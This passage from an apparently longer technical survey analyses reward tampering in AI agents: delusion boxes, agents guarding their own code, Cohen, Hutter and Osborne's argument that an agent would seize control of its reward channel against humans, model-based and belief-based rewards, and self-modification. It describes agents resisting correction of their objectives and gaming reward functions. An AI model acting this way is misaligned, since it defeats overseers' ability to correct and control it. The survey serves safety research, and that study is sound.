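Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs, though they give proofs where they can. The inequality for the reinforcement-learning agent follows from a short calculation. The claim about the knowledge-seeking agent applies to an optimal version that already knows its environment, and they only expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

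### Why the reward maximiser protects its own code

So far the agent risks nothing by using the box, because nothing in the environment can damage the agent. The same is true of AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player acts on the game from outside, and no event in the game can overwrite the player's policy.

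Ring and Orseau drop this assumption in the second half of their paper. They place the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it, while an infinitely fast computer outside runs whatever code is there. They also define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They then argue that an optimal reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent, under these conditions:

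- The agent's program can only be the original or a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box output 0.
- The agent can alter its reward and still receive all the information that comes from the inner environment, including its true reward.
- The agent already knows how its environment works, and it looks as far ahead as the survival agent does.

The optimal agent keeps the box set to a reward of 1 while its original code is running, and the reward drops to 0 if the simpleton takes over. Reward is therefore 1 exactly when the code is intact, just like the survival agent's utility. With the same utilities and horizon, the two agents choose the same actions. The reinforcement-learning agent protects its code because only that code keeps the box set to 1, not because it has acquired a separate desire to survive.

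The result depends much on the condition about the simpleton. If the replacement program left the box at 1, the reward would keep coming and the agent would have no reason to resist being replaced. The second condition also matters, because an agent that had to blind itself could not watch for threats. Ring and Orseau believe the result has a more general meaning and call its circumstances "reasonable", but they treat its extension to learning agents as a plausible assumption.

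The other agents also need to stay intact. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent needs information about the world to live longer, but gathering it means making prediction errors, which Ring and Orseau call a cruel dilemma. The knowledge-seeking agent protects its code too, because it needs its intelligence to keep learning, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it.

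Survival is not a good guide to competent behaviour. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever it takes a certain action. After enough experience of this, the agent never tries the action again, so it never finds out whether the danger has passed.

In a later model, Orseau and Ring treated the agent as only a collection of bits inside the computation that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. The survival result has the opposite weakness, because only its very restrictive assumptions make its conclusion definite.

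### Dewey's case against reward maximisers

At the same 2011 conference, Dewey (2011) asked in *Learning What to Value* whether people could put a very intelligent reward maximiser to good use. Dewey pointed out that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which isn't a human goal. Such an agent serves people only while serving them is its best route to reward, so its designers have to make sure every other route stays worse.

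Greater intelligence makes an agent more useful, but it also makes tampering harder to prevent, because a more intelligent agent can find more ways to tamper. In the detection example, the agent did honest work worth 7 because overseers caught tampering 10% of the time. If a more intelligent agent reduces the detection rate to 1%, tampering is worth about 9.2, so it switches to tampering.

But a more intelligent agent should also get better at its task. If honest work comes to earn 0.95 per step, its value is 9.5 and the agent goes back to the task. Dewey's argument therefore holds only if intelligence raises the reward from the shortcut more than the reward from honest work. That is plausible in the long run for most tasks, because a reward signal the agent controls can stay at its maximum while difficult work keeps producing some failures. Still, not every gain in intelligence necessarily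 makes tampering more likely.

*Reward button alignment* is more hopeful about an agent that wants people to press its reward button. A button press is conspicuous and comes immediately before each reward, so training could instil a desire for it more easily than a desire to be helpful. But the proposal assumes that security around the button and the people is good enough to leave the agent no other feasible way to get what it wants. Dewey's argument is a reason to expect that assumption to fail eventually.

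### From ambiguous evidence to an experiment

These arguments begin with an agent that already treats the reward signal as its goal. But an agent could conclude from its experience that reward comes from doing the task well. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne consider this possibility in "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" (*AI Magazine*, 2022).

Their example gives the designers every advantage. As Cohen and Hutter explain in an article for The Decoder, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera watches the box, and the agent receives the number as its reward. Two hypotheses fit all of the agent's past experience:

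- Distal model: reward equals the number on the box.
- Proximal model: reward equals the number the camera sees.

An agent that believes the distal model will try to improve the world, while one that believes the proximal model has reason to take control of whatever the camera sees. Past rewards can't show which model is correct, because the two numbers have always been the same.

Cohen goes through the paper's six assumptions in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview. In outline, they are:

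1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments to tell the two apart are cheap.
5. If the agent has a rich enough set of actions, some course of action probably lets it take lasting control of its reward, against human opposition if necessary.
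6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent runs an experiment, such as putting a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The agent then receives a reward equal to the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, it maximises the number that the camera records. This happens even though the agent reasons correctly and the designers correctly measured how good the world is.

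A long horizon gives the agent more reason to test the proximal model. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step honestly and would earn 1 per step if the proximal model were true and the agent controlled the camera's view. It gives the proximal model a probability of only 1%, and testing it means giving up one step's reward. With 1,000 steps left, the expected gain from testing is 0.01 × 0.4 × 999, or about 4, well above the 0.6 given up. With five steps left, the expected gain is only 0.016, so the agent doesn't test. The break-even point is 151 steps.

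For an honest reward of 0.6, Ring and Orseau's formula gives a threshold probability of about 0.71. It applies to an agent that must either commit itself to the box or leave it alone. An agent needs far less confidence if it can run one test that sacrifices little reward, then return to work if the test fails. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument therefore applies even to agents that think the designers' interpretation is probably right.

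The last two assumptions make tampering catastrophic. No finite effort can make a camera perfectly safe, so the agent can always use more energy to protect it from asteroids, cosmic rays or human interference. In their article, Cohen and Hutter argue that people would have to compete with the agent for all the usable energy on Earth, and would lose. The agent's motive resembles that of Ring and Orseau's survival agent, but this agent defends the whole channel that supplies its reward.

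### Objections and replies

Cohen and Hutter asked other scholars to respond, and much of the discussion since then concerns the third assumption, since an agent might find the intended meaning of reward much more natural than a hypothesis about cameras and wires. In a forum reply, Cohen answers that even if the intended meaning is quite a bit more plausible, the agent will still test the alternative if the test requires little sacrifice and the horizon is long. He accepts chess as an exception, because "I get reward for winning" is so much simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth running a chess program that the agent would not use a move to test the alternative.

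This concession is significant because it makes the result depend on how a particular agent weighs hypotheses, which nobody can determine in advance for a trained neural network. Cohen argues that the exception will disappear as agents take on work that already requires them to understand computers, cameras and people, because the proximal model will then need few new concepts.

In the Hear This Idea interview, one of the hosts suggests covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that the resulting numbers do not count. Cohen replies that if people send that message by pressing a button, the proximal model can accommodate it by treating reward as what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. This makes the model slightly more complex, and he leaves open whether enough such corrections could make an agent disregard it.

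The other host asks why the agent would not just rewrite the memory cell that holds its reward, which seems much easier than taking over the world. Cohen answers that this would not be enough, because people would notice and shut the agent down the next day. He adds that other advanced agents would not work as guards if they also maximise reward, because the agent can offer them permanent maximum reward for standing aside and they have no reason to refuse.

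Researchers also disagree about whether such an agent has learned incorrectly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) classes reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that fits its training but later proves wrong. Cohen describes misgeneralisation as a failure to keep an open mind, whereas his tampering agent considers both hypotheses, tests them and correctly predicts its future rewards. If he is right, better learning will not prevent tampering, because it leads the agent to tamper with the camera.

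A separate objection is that trained systems may not aim at reward at all, which challenges the argument's first premise. Cohen thinks an agent with a sufficiently short horizon does escape the argument, because experiments would use up too much of the time it cares about. He also doubts that moderately capable agents would tamper, since people would switch them off for anything that looked bad, but this depends on overseers noticing and objecting. Africa and Ting's small models could inflate their grades without taking over the world, and nobody penalised them for it.

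## Utility computed from a learned model of the world

An agent that sees a chessboard only through a camera can't score the board directly, and if it scores the camera image, it has an incentive to use a delusion box. In 2012, Hibbard proposed that such an agent should instead score the state of the world according to its own best model. He based the idea on ordinary human motives. For example, he cares about his dogs' happiness and treats what he sees and hears as evidence of it. When they are out of sight and quiet, he infers that they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably content.

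### From history to model to score

The agent first looks for the program that best explains its history h of actions and observations. Each candidate program q takes in the agent's actions and produces observations with certain probabilities. The agent picks

λ(h) = the q with the largest P(h | q) · ρ(q)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that q would have produced the observations in h, and ρ(q) is a prior that, as in AIXI, halves with every extra bit of program length. In Hibbard's example, a program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so it produces the sequence 1, 0, 1 with probability 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that tosses a fair coin produces the same sequence with probability 0.125. If the coin program is just one bit shorter, the agent chooses it and needs more data before it adopts the longer program. No known algorithm finds the best program in general,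 so a real agent would have to search a limited set or accept a good approximation.

The chosen program usually has internal variables that never appear in the observations. Write z for one possible history of their values. The designers supply a function u_q(h, z) that scores such a history, and the agent averages over the possibilities:

u(h) = sum over z of P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Suppose the utility is 1 if a lamp in the next room is on and 0 if it is off. An agent that has never seen the lamp but assigns a probability of 0.7 to it being on computes u(h) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

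The protection against delusion depends on the history h containing the agent's actions as well as its observations. If the agent tapes a photograph of a lit lamp over its camera, its model predicts an image of a lit lamp whether the real one is on or off. The image is then no evidence about the lamp, so the probability stays at 0.7. An agent that ignored its own action would become more confident that the lamp is lit and score the photograph as a success. Hibbard points out that Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning and goal-seeking agents compute utility from observations alone, so it is unsurprising that they use the box.

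### An agent that can overwrite its own view

Hibbard's first example is a world with three hidden variables, s, r and v, each of which is true or false. They change at every step by these rules:

s_t = r_{t−1} xor v_{t−1} with probability 0.99, and the opposite value with probability 0.01

r_t = s_{t−1}

v_t = r_{t−1}

The operation "xor" gives true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The agent observes two further variables, o and p. Normally o shows s and p shows v, and it never observes r. However, the agent also has a simple delusion box: if it sets an action variable b to true, o and p show whatever values it chooses.

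At every step, the agent also makes a guess, a. Its utility is 1 if the guess equals r and 0 otherwise. The designers can't refer to r by name, because the agent hasn't learned its model yet and the variable may have any name in it. They instead define the target as the environment variable that the agent doesn't observe in o or p. This utility function takes effect only after a long training period in which the agent learns a model of the world.

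The agent can learn about a variable it never sees from patterns in its view. Apart from the occasional flip, the view usually runs through a repeating sequence of seven pairs of values. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so the same pair is followed by different pairs at different points in the sequence, and something outside the view must help determine which comes next. When the agent overwrites its view for a few steps and then stops, the sequence usually continues as if nothing had interrupted it. Hibbard wrote a short program that tested all 1,458 candidates of the simplest possible form, and the only ones that fitted were the true rules and a version that swaps the two inputs of xor. An agent that looks for the shortest explanation therefore learns to distinguish the world from its view of the world.

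The rules also determine what the agent loses by blinding itself. Since r_t equals s_{t−1}, an agent that saw s one step ago knows the target for certain. (Hibbard's 2015 book puts its accuracy while watching at 0.99, but the equations make it exact.) Substituting the second and third rules into the first gives

s_t = s_{t−2} xor s_{t−3}, with a 0.01 chance of a flip

If s₀ is the last value the agent saw, the targets after one and two unseen steps are s₁ and s₂. The agent computes each from two values it already knows, so each guess is right with probability 0.99. After three unseen steps, the target is s₃ = s₁ xor s₀, again subject to a flip, and an earlier flip in s₁ also affects it. The guess is right if neither flip happened or both did, which has probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.9802. In general, if n possible flips affect the target, the guess is right with probability (1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2.

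| Unseen steps | Flips that matter | Probability of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.9802 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.9706 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.9612 |
| 70 | 40 | 0.72 |

The probability tends to 0.5, no better than a coin toss. This probability is also the agent's expected utility at each step, because a correct guess is worth 1. The agent gains nothing to offset the loss, since the values it writes into o and p do not change r or provide any information about it. The agent therefore leaves b false. This argument is Hibbard's proof that the agent will not choose the delusion box.

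The margin is small, though. One unseen step lowers utility by 0.01 only once, since the agent regains certainty as soon as it looks again. If each look took effort worth 0.02, the agent would do better to skip some of them. So the result shows only that an agent of this kind has no reason to feed itself false readings, not that it will always keep its sensors running.

In Hibbard's second example, the agent can see the variable that matters but has to predict it one step ahead. The variable keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random one. An agent that watches the variable is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875, while one that can't see it averages 0.5. If the utility function compared the guess with the observation o instead of the underlying variable s, the agent could write its own guess into o and score 1 every time,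 which would make the delusion box its best choice.

### When looking stops paying

Two small worlds don't prove the result in general, but Hibbard argues that it should hold elsewhere because an agent has to sharpen the probabilities in its utility sum to get a high score. That is true of guessing games but not of every utility function. With the lamp, the agent's expected utility is 0.7. If it looks, it will find the lamp on with probability 0.7 and off with probability 0.3, so its expected utility is still 0.7. Looking raises expected utility only if the agent can act on what it finds. If it can press a switch when the lamp turns out to be off, which lowers utility by 0.1, looking raises the expected total to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. Pressing the switch without looking would probably turn the lamp off.

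Hibbard acknowledges that an agent no longer needs to observe the world if the world is deterministic and the agent has learned it accurately, because it can then predict everything. In the first example, replacing 0.99 with 1 would let the agent guess correctly forever after a few observations. It would then be indifferent between continuing to observe and blinding itself.

In his 2015 book, he replies that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent can learn to predict it perfectly. This helps only if the randomness affects something the agent values and can still influence. An agent that has finished its task, or can no longer affect the outcome, may be as indifferent in a random world as in a deterministic one. Indifference is a much weaker problem than the one Ring and Orseau described, because their reward maximiser has a reason to seek out the box. But an indifferent agent might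 cover its camera for some trivial gain, such as saving power.

### Tying words to a model's concepts

The utility function is the most demanding part of the proposal, because designers have to write it before the agent has learned its model and can't know what the model's variables will be. Hibbard distinguishes three situations. In chess, the designers know the whole environment and can program the model and the utility function together. In an environment they know nothing about, they can't write a model-based utility function at all. The physical world is in between. Designers know that it contains people, businesses, crops and pollutants, and they can describe these in text, images or sound. An algorithm then has to find the structures in the learned model that fit the descriptions. Hibbard assumes such an algorithm exists and does not discuss how it works.

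Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. To use it, the agent needs to find the part of its model that represents this particular man, then the part that represents his health. The designers name John Smith in their specification, but the model need not have a variable for him. It might represent his health across thousands of numbers, or track his cells without grouping them into a person. If nothing in the model fits, Hibbard says, the agent either fails or keeps learning in case a match emerges. The specification for the three-variable world worked because exactly one variable was hidden, and a second hidden variable would have made it ambiguous.

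A wrong match could be worse than no match. Suppose John Smith's health and his medical record agreed throughout training, so that both are in the model and both fit the designers' examples. If the algorithm picks the record, the agent has a reason to falsify it, even though its model is accurate and it knows that he is ill. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's example of the number on the box and the number the camera records has the same ambiguity. Computing utility from a world model removes the incentive to fool the sensors only if the utility function refers to what the designers care about and not to a later sign of it.

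Researchers can avoid the ambiguity in a world small enough to write down. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, simulates a few people who may ask for water. Harm depends on what happens to the person who asked, such as missing a deadline or receiving poisoned water, regardless of any report that all went well. In the protected version, the trained networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. But each network receives a fixed description of the situation, drawn from 27 roles that Balogh defined in advance. He leaves for later work a version of the matching problem, which is how to recover the same description from differently worded requests.

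*Natural Latents* (2025) studies when one agent's concepts have a counterpart in another's. Its central condition is that a variable explains why different parts of the data are related and can also be worked out from the separate parts. The bias of a coin is a rough example. Once you know the bias, the first thousand tosses don't help you predict the next thousand, and you can estimate the bias from either thousand. The paper proves that conditions of this kind are necessary and sufficient to guarantee a translation. This is encouraging for Hibbard's assumption because it suggests that some concepts will appear in any good model of the same world. But the result only guarantees that a counterpart exists. As the paper acknowledges, agents still have to work out which words refer to which variables.

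### Utility functions that endorse delusion

Even if the words and variables match perfectly, another problem remains. Everitt and Hutter find Hibbard's argument convincing, but they show that scoring states of the world isn't enough by itself. The agent's sensors are part of the world, so a utility function over states may depend on the condition of the sensors.

To make this precise, they split a state into an inner state š, such as the position on the chessboard, and the function d that the judge's reward passes through before it reaches the agent. Their troublesome utility function is

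u_RL(š, d) = d(u′(š))

where u′ is the reward that the judge issues. Suppose the agent has lost the game, so that u′(š) = −1, but it has fixed its sensor to report 1. Then u_RL is 1, the highest possible value. In the earlier chess table, this utility maximiser would value altering the sensor at 1.0, exactly as the reward maximiser did. It has no false belief about the board. It simply has a utility function that values a stuck sensor.

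Everitt and Hutter rule this out by requiring u(š, d) to have the same value for every d. They call such a function inner-state-based. When the agent computes its expected utility, the probabilities of the different sensor conditions then add up and drop out:

V(a) = sum over š of B(š | a) · u(š)

As in the chess example, altering only the sensors can't change this total. An approximate version of this result has also been proved. If the condition of the sensors can shift utility by at most ε, it can shift the value of any action by at most ε. When the agent compares two actions, these errors can add up, so it might sacrifice up to 2ε of real utility for a delusion.

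The theorem is more general than Hibbard's examples, but it covers an agent that acts only once. Such an agent is indifferent to the state of its sensors, because it has no later choices for them to inform. The agents in Hibbard's examples do have later choices to make, which gives them a reason to keep their sensors working.

Hibbard replied in private communication that his model-based utility functions are "different in spirit" from inner-state-based ones. Everitt and Hutter report this in a footnote, without giving his reasons, and answer that a similar argument seems to work for both. Hibbard's formula needs some condition to exclude utility functions that return the observed reward. It allows u_q to be any function of h and z, and h includes everything the agent observes, so a designer could write such a function. Both of his examples avoid this because they score a variable of the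 environment. But to check the condition, designers would have to find the part of the model that represents the sensors, which may be unreadable if the model is a neural network.

### Rewarding beliefs or histories

Everitt and colleagues adapt Hibbard's idea to reinforcement learning. The reward function takes the agent's belief state as input instead of the latest observation. The belief state is whatever summary of the past the agent uses to predict the future, such as a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. Observations serve only to keep the beliefs accurate. The alternative, which they call a history-based reward, is to give the reward function the full record of actions and observations.

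Their input-tampering gridworld shows how these differ from an ordinary reward that depends only on the latest view. The agent can cover its four-tile view with fake diamonds, but if it tries to add a fifth, all the fakes disappear. The table is for the case where the goal area fills the agent's view and there is one real diamond.

| Behaviour | Reward per step from latest view | From accurate beliefs | From history |
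|---|---|---|---|
| Push the diamond into the goal area and stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cover the view with fakes and go to the goal area | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the diamond in, then cover the view | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The history column uses a construction from Everitt and colleagues' proof of their Claim 7. A reward function that takes the full history as input can depend on whether the agent has followed a particular deterministic policy. So if any deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a history-based reward function that rewards only that policy. In the gridworld, the agent gets a reward only if it steps up, steps right and then stops.

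This proves that a suitable function exists, but it isn't much practical help, because a designer who knew the right moves could program them directly without a learning agent. A useful function has to recognise success by any route, using a record that may include fakes. It also wouldn't stop an agent from replacing the reward function, since the old function would no longer determine the reward.

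A belief state is computed from the history, so a history-based reward can express any task that a belief-based reward can. The advantage of beliefs is convenience, because the agent has already separated the real diamonds from the fakes. As the last row of the table shows, an agent with a belief-based reward can still cover its view after the job is done, but it gains nothing by doing so.

The belief column depends on the agent keeping track of the real diamond behind the fakes. In this gridworld, the fakes can be removed, so the diamond's current location affects what the agent sees later, and a model trained to predict observations does better if it represents the diamond. If the fakes were permanent and covered everything, the diamond would never affect another observation, and representing it would not improve the model's predictions. Everitt and colleagues therefore require that some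 possible future observations reveal progress on the task. Hibbard's three-variable world meets this requirement because the hidden sequence reappears whenever the agent stops overwriting its view.

### Beliefs that the reward function misreads

Even if an agent's beliefs are accurate, the reward function must interpret them correctly. Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent may otherwise game the reward function by entering belief states that the function misinterprets.

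Suppose an agent's belief state contains two numbers: x, the number of diamonds it believes are in the goal area, and y, the number of fakes it believes are on its lens. The designers train a reward function on examples without tampering, so y is always 0. The functions R = x and R = x + y fit these examples equally well, and training happens to produce the second. The agent then covers its view with four fakes. It correctly believes that x = 0 and y = 4, and it receives a reward of 4.

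The agent in this case tampers with its view even though its beliefs are accurate, because the reward function scores a belief about tampering as if it were a belief about success. The designers could add staged examples with fake images on the lens, which would show that R = x + y is wrong. That works for the kinds of tampering they think of, but a capable agent may find others.

In the diamond example, the agent's model is right and only the reading of it is wrong. Hibbard discusses a different problem, which is inaccurate models. He argues that agents with such models will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading, like someone who models a pistol as a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. That is a fair reply to the worry that a bad model would bring the delusion problem back, but it doesn't help when an accurate model is misread.

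Further training can also cause a reward function to misinterpret the agent's belief states. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one version of a model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while another version represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the first version would encourage the opposite behaviour if the agent switched to the second. Whether the agent would try to keep its old model depends on how it evaluates its future plans. As long as the model stays the same, the relationship between states of the world and belief states is at least stable, so a reward function could in principle learn to interpret the belief states.

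### Scoring the internal states of neural networks

Some robotics researchers now build planners that score the internal states of a learned model. A joint-embedding world model encodes each camera image as a long list of numbers and learns to predict how the list will change with the robot's actions. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), designers specify the task with a picture of the desired result. The planner generates many sequences of actions, predicts the final encoding for each, and scores it by the average squared difference from the encoded goal picture. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, then the planner runs again. According to *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026), designers have written this scoring rule by hand after training in every joint-embedding world model deployed so far. *Planning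 as Likelihood Evaluation* proposes taking the rule from the model's own training objective.

The picture replaces Hibbard's verbal specification, and the designers don't need to know what any of the numbers in the encoding mean. But this is not yet a belief-based reward, because the encoding depends only on an image. A printed copy of the goal picture held in front of the lens gives the same encoding as the goal itself, and the cost function falls to zero. If a robot could do this and its model predicted the result, the planner would choose it. To prevent this, the encoding would have to summarise the past, as a belief state does, so that the robot could distinguish a cup from a photograph of one.

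Such planners also lack the incentive that keeps Hibbard's agent observing the world. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) compares them with agents from the theory of active inference, which value learning about the state of the world as well as reaching a goal. It finds that no current joint-embedding world model computes a value for such learning. It also notes that the usual cost function relies on the assumption that distance between encodings tracks distance from the goal in the world.

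Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that LeJEPA can learn an exact model of the world under strong assumptions. LeJEPA is a training method that gives related images similar encodings while keeping the encodings as a whole normally distributed. If the world's true variables are independent and normally distributed and change according to a simple random process, the best possible encoding recovers all of them, up to a rotation or reflection. Both preserve distances, so planning with a cost that they leave unchanged gives the same plan as planning with the true variables.

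Most things a designer cares about are not like that. *DSReg* (2026) gives the example of a household robot that should slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. Suppose the encoding has rotated the two positions by 45 degrees:

z₁ = (cup + knife)/√2

z₂ = (cup − knife)/√2

The encoding has lost no information, since (z₁ + z₂)/√2 gives the position of the cup. But if a designer takes z₁ to be the cup and rewards changes in it, moving either the cup or the knife by one unit earns about 0.71, and the robot scores most by moving both. *DSReg* is designed to recover the variables individually, which would remove the mixing, but someone would still have to establish which variable is the cup.

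Klindt and colleagues also prove that, within the class of worlds they consider, the guarantee holds only for normally distributed variables. They argue that many task-relevant variables are sums of small effects and so are approximately normal. But whether a diamond is in the goal area is a yes-or-no question, and the theorem does not cover such variables.

Researchers have tried to read rewards directly from a language model's internal activity. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several such attempts and notes that earlier work had not identified how the information is organised inside the network. In the most relevant example, *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues trained the model Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own factual errors. They first had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grade a set of attempted corrections. They then trained probes,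 small networks that read Gemma's internal activity, to predict the grades, and used these predictions as part of the reward. Over the first 300 training steps, computing rewards cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had done all the grading.

The full system reduced false claims by 58%, which includes the effect of flagging doubtful claims, inserting corrections and choosing the best of 32 attempts. The trained model alone made 10% fewer false claims. Its answers contained almost as many checkable claims as before training (an average of 63.4, compared with 63.6), so the reduction did not come from saying less.

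A model rewarded for its own internal activity might learn to produce activity that the probes score highly without becoming more accurate. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the trained model's text, so the trained model couldn't change the network that the probes were reading. Unlike in Hibbard's proposal, the reward depends on what a separate, fixed network represents about the text, not on the agent's own beliefs. The trained model could still earn undeserved reward by finding text that the frozen copy misjudges or the probes misread. In these experiments, learning to make good corrections proved easier than evading the probes, but the researchers say this may change with more training.

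## Judging future plans by the present objective

An agent that scores its model of the world has no reason to fool its sensors, but it may still have a reason to rewrite the scoring function. Schmidhuber addressed this in his self-rewriting Gödel machine by having it score each imagined future with the objective it holds when it makes the plan. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation.

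### Holding the scoring function fixed

Write S_t for the state at time t and Θ_t for the reward function that the agent will have by then. At time k, the two kinds of agent choose their actions to maximise the expected value of different sums:

Standard agent: sum over t > k of R(S_t; Θ_t)

Current-reward-function agent: sum over t > k of R(S_t; Θ_k)

A standard agent can increase its total reward by improving future states or by installing a reward function that gives higher rewards. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function, Θ_k, can only do so by improving future states, because Θ_k is already fixed when it acts.

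On the board with two switches, a standard agent flips the diamond parameter so that it can earn 3 per step by collecting everything. The starting function rewards rocks and penalises diamonds, so it scores two rocks and a diamond at 2 − 1 = 1 and two rocks alone at 2. An agent that plans with the starting function therefore has no reason to flip the switch.

An agent that judges future plans by its present objective has no reason to install an easier one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. After typing the command, the agent would have no reason to play well and would win fewer games. Its present utility function counts wins, so the agent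 has no reason to type the command.

This principle protects only the scoring function. The agent might still alter the chess program to make it report wins, so designers also need a remedy for input tampering.

### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues model self-modification by splitting every action into two parts. One part affects the world, and the other selects the utility function or policy that the agent will have at the next step. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time. They then compare three ways of calculating value:

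- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present function and assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions.
- A realistic agent also uses its present function, but it correctly predicts how its modified self will act.

Suppose the chess agent wins 60% of its games, but would win 10% if it installed the function that always returns 1 and then moved arbitrarily. The agents would then value a future game as follows.

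| Agent | Value if it keeps its function | Value if it installs the easy one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Installs it |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.1 | Keeps its function |

Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that always installing the constant function is optimal for the hedonistic agent, since no policy can do better than a utility of 1 at every step. In the worst case, the agent then aims only to survive so that it keeps receiving this utility. The ignorant agent does not aim to modify itself, but it may do so by accident, for example by damaging its own circuits.

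The realistic agent modifies itself only in ways that keep its actions optimal under its original utility function. Hibbard had already shown that an agent of this kind won't modify its utility function if it makes only changes that bring a strict gain. The later theorem drops that condition and covers every optimal policy. Everitt, Filan and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", because the agent maximises the original function and they measure performance by that same function. The theorem is still useful because it shows that designers don't need to penalise self-modification. A blanket penalty would also discourage harmless changes, such as faster code.

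The original function may be wrong, and a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to replace it. If the utility function is supposed to change as the agent learns, the agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. It may also stop exploring, because trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility.

### Time inconsistency and the two ways to plan

A current-reward-function agent's reward function may change, and the agent will then pursue different plans. For example, it might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, then push them out again to make room for diamonds after the user corrects its reward function. Such behaviour is called time-inconsistent. Designers have to decide whether the agent should take future changes to its reward function into account when it plans.

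Everitt and colleagues call an agent TI-considering, where TI stands for time inconsistency, if it expects its later actions to serve whatever objective it has by then. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if all its later actions will serve its present objective. Both agents switch to a new objective once it is in place, so they differ only in how they behave before the change.

The table gives the score per step that each agent expects on the board with two rocks and one diamond. Both use the starting function.

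| Choice | What the agent would really collect afterwards | Score expected by a TI-considering agent | Score expected by a TI-ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the function alone | Two rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Visit the user | One diamond | −1 | 2 |
| Flip the diamond parameter | Everything | 1 | 2 |
| Flip the rock parameter | Nothing | 0 | 2 |

The TI-considering agent avoids the user and both parameter tiles, and gathers rocks. It has not tampered with the parameters, but its intended reward is −2 per step, because it has protected a mistaken objective from correction.

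The TI-ignoring agent expects to gather two rocks whatever it does to its function, so it takes the shortest route. The user stands directly between the agent and the objects, while the parameter tiles are out of the way. The agent therefore walks through the user's tile, gets the correct function and gathers the diamond.

This good result depends on the layout. If the user stood in a far corner, the TI-ignoring agent would never go there and would keep collecting rocks. If a parameter tile lay on its path, the agent would step on it. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice of design depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that it lets the user change it.

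### The goal-preservation argument

Stephen Omohundro predicted that almost any capable system would behave as the TI-considering agent does. A system will achieve more of its present goal if its future self pursues the same goal, so it has a reason to protect that goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, he gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning books, it would spend its future working against what it now values.

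An agent's drive to preserve its goals doesn't make it refuse every change to them. According to *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot would resist a change that made it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. But a system that had become very poor might accept payment for adding a marketer's products to its goals, since refusing could be worse for its existing goals.

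Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this kind of argument needs further assumptions. An agent may have several goals, and some of them, such as respect for people's preferences, could conflict with protecting itself. An agent therefore won't necessarily pursue self-preservation overall just because it helps one goal. This is a fair objection to claims about all capable agents, but it is less reassuring to a designer. Designers most need correction to work when the objective is wrong, and a wrong objective may not include enough respect for people's preferences to make the agent accept correction.

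### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

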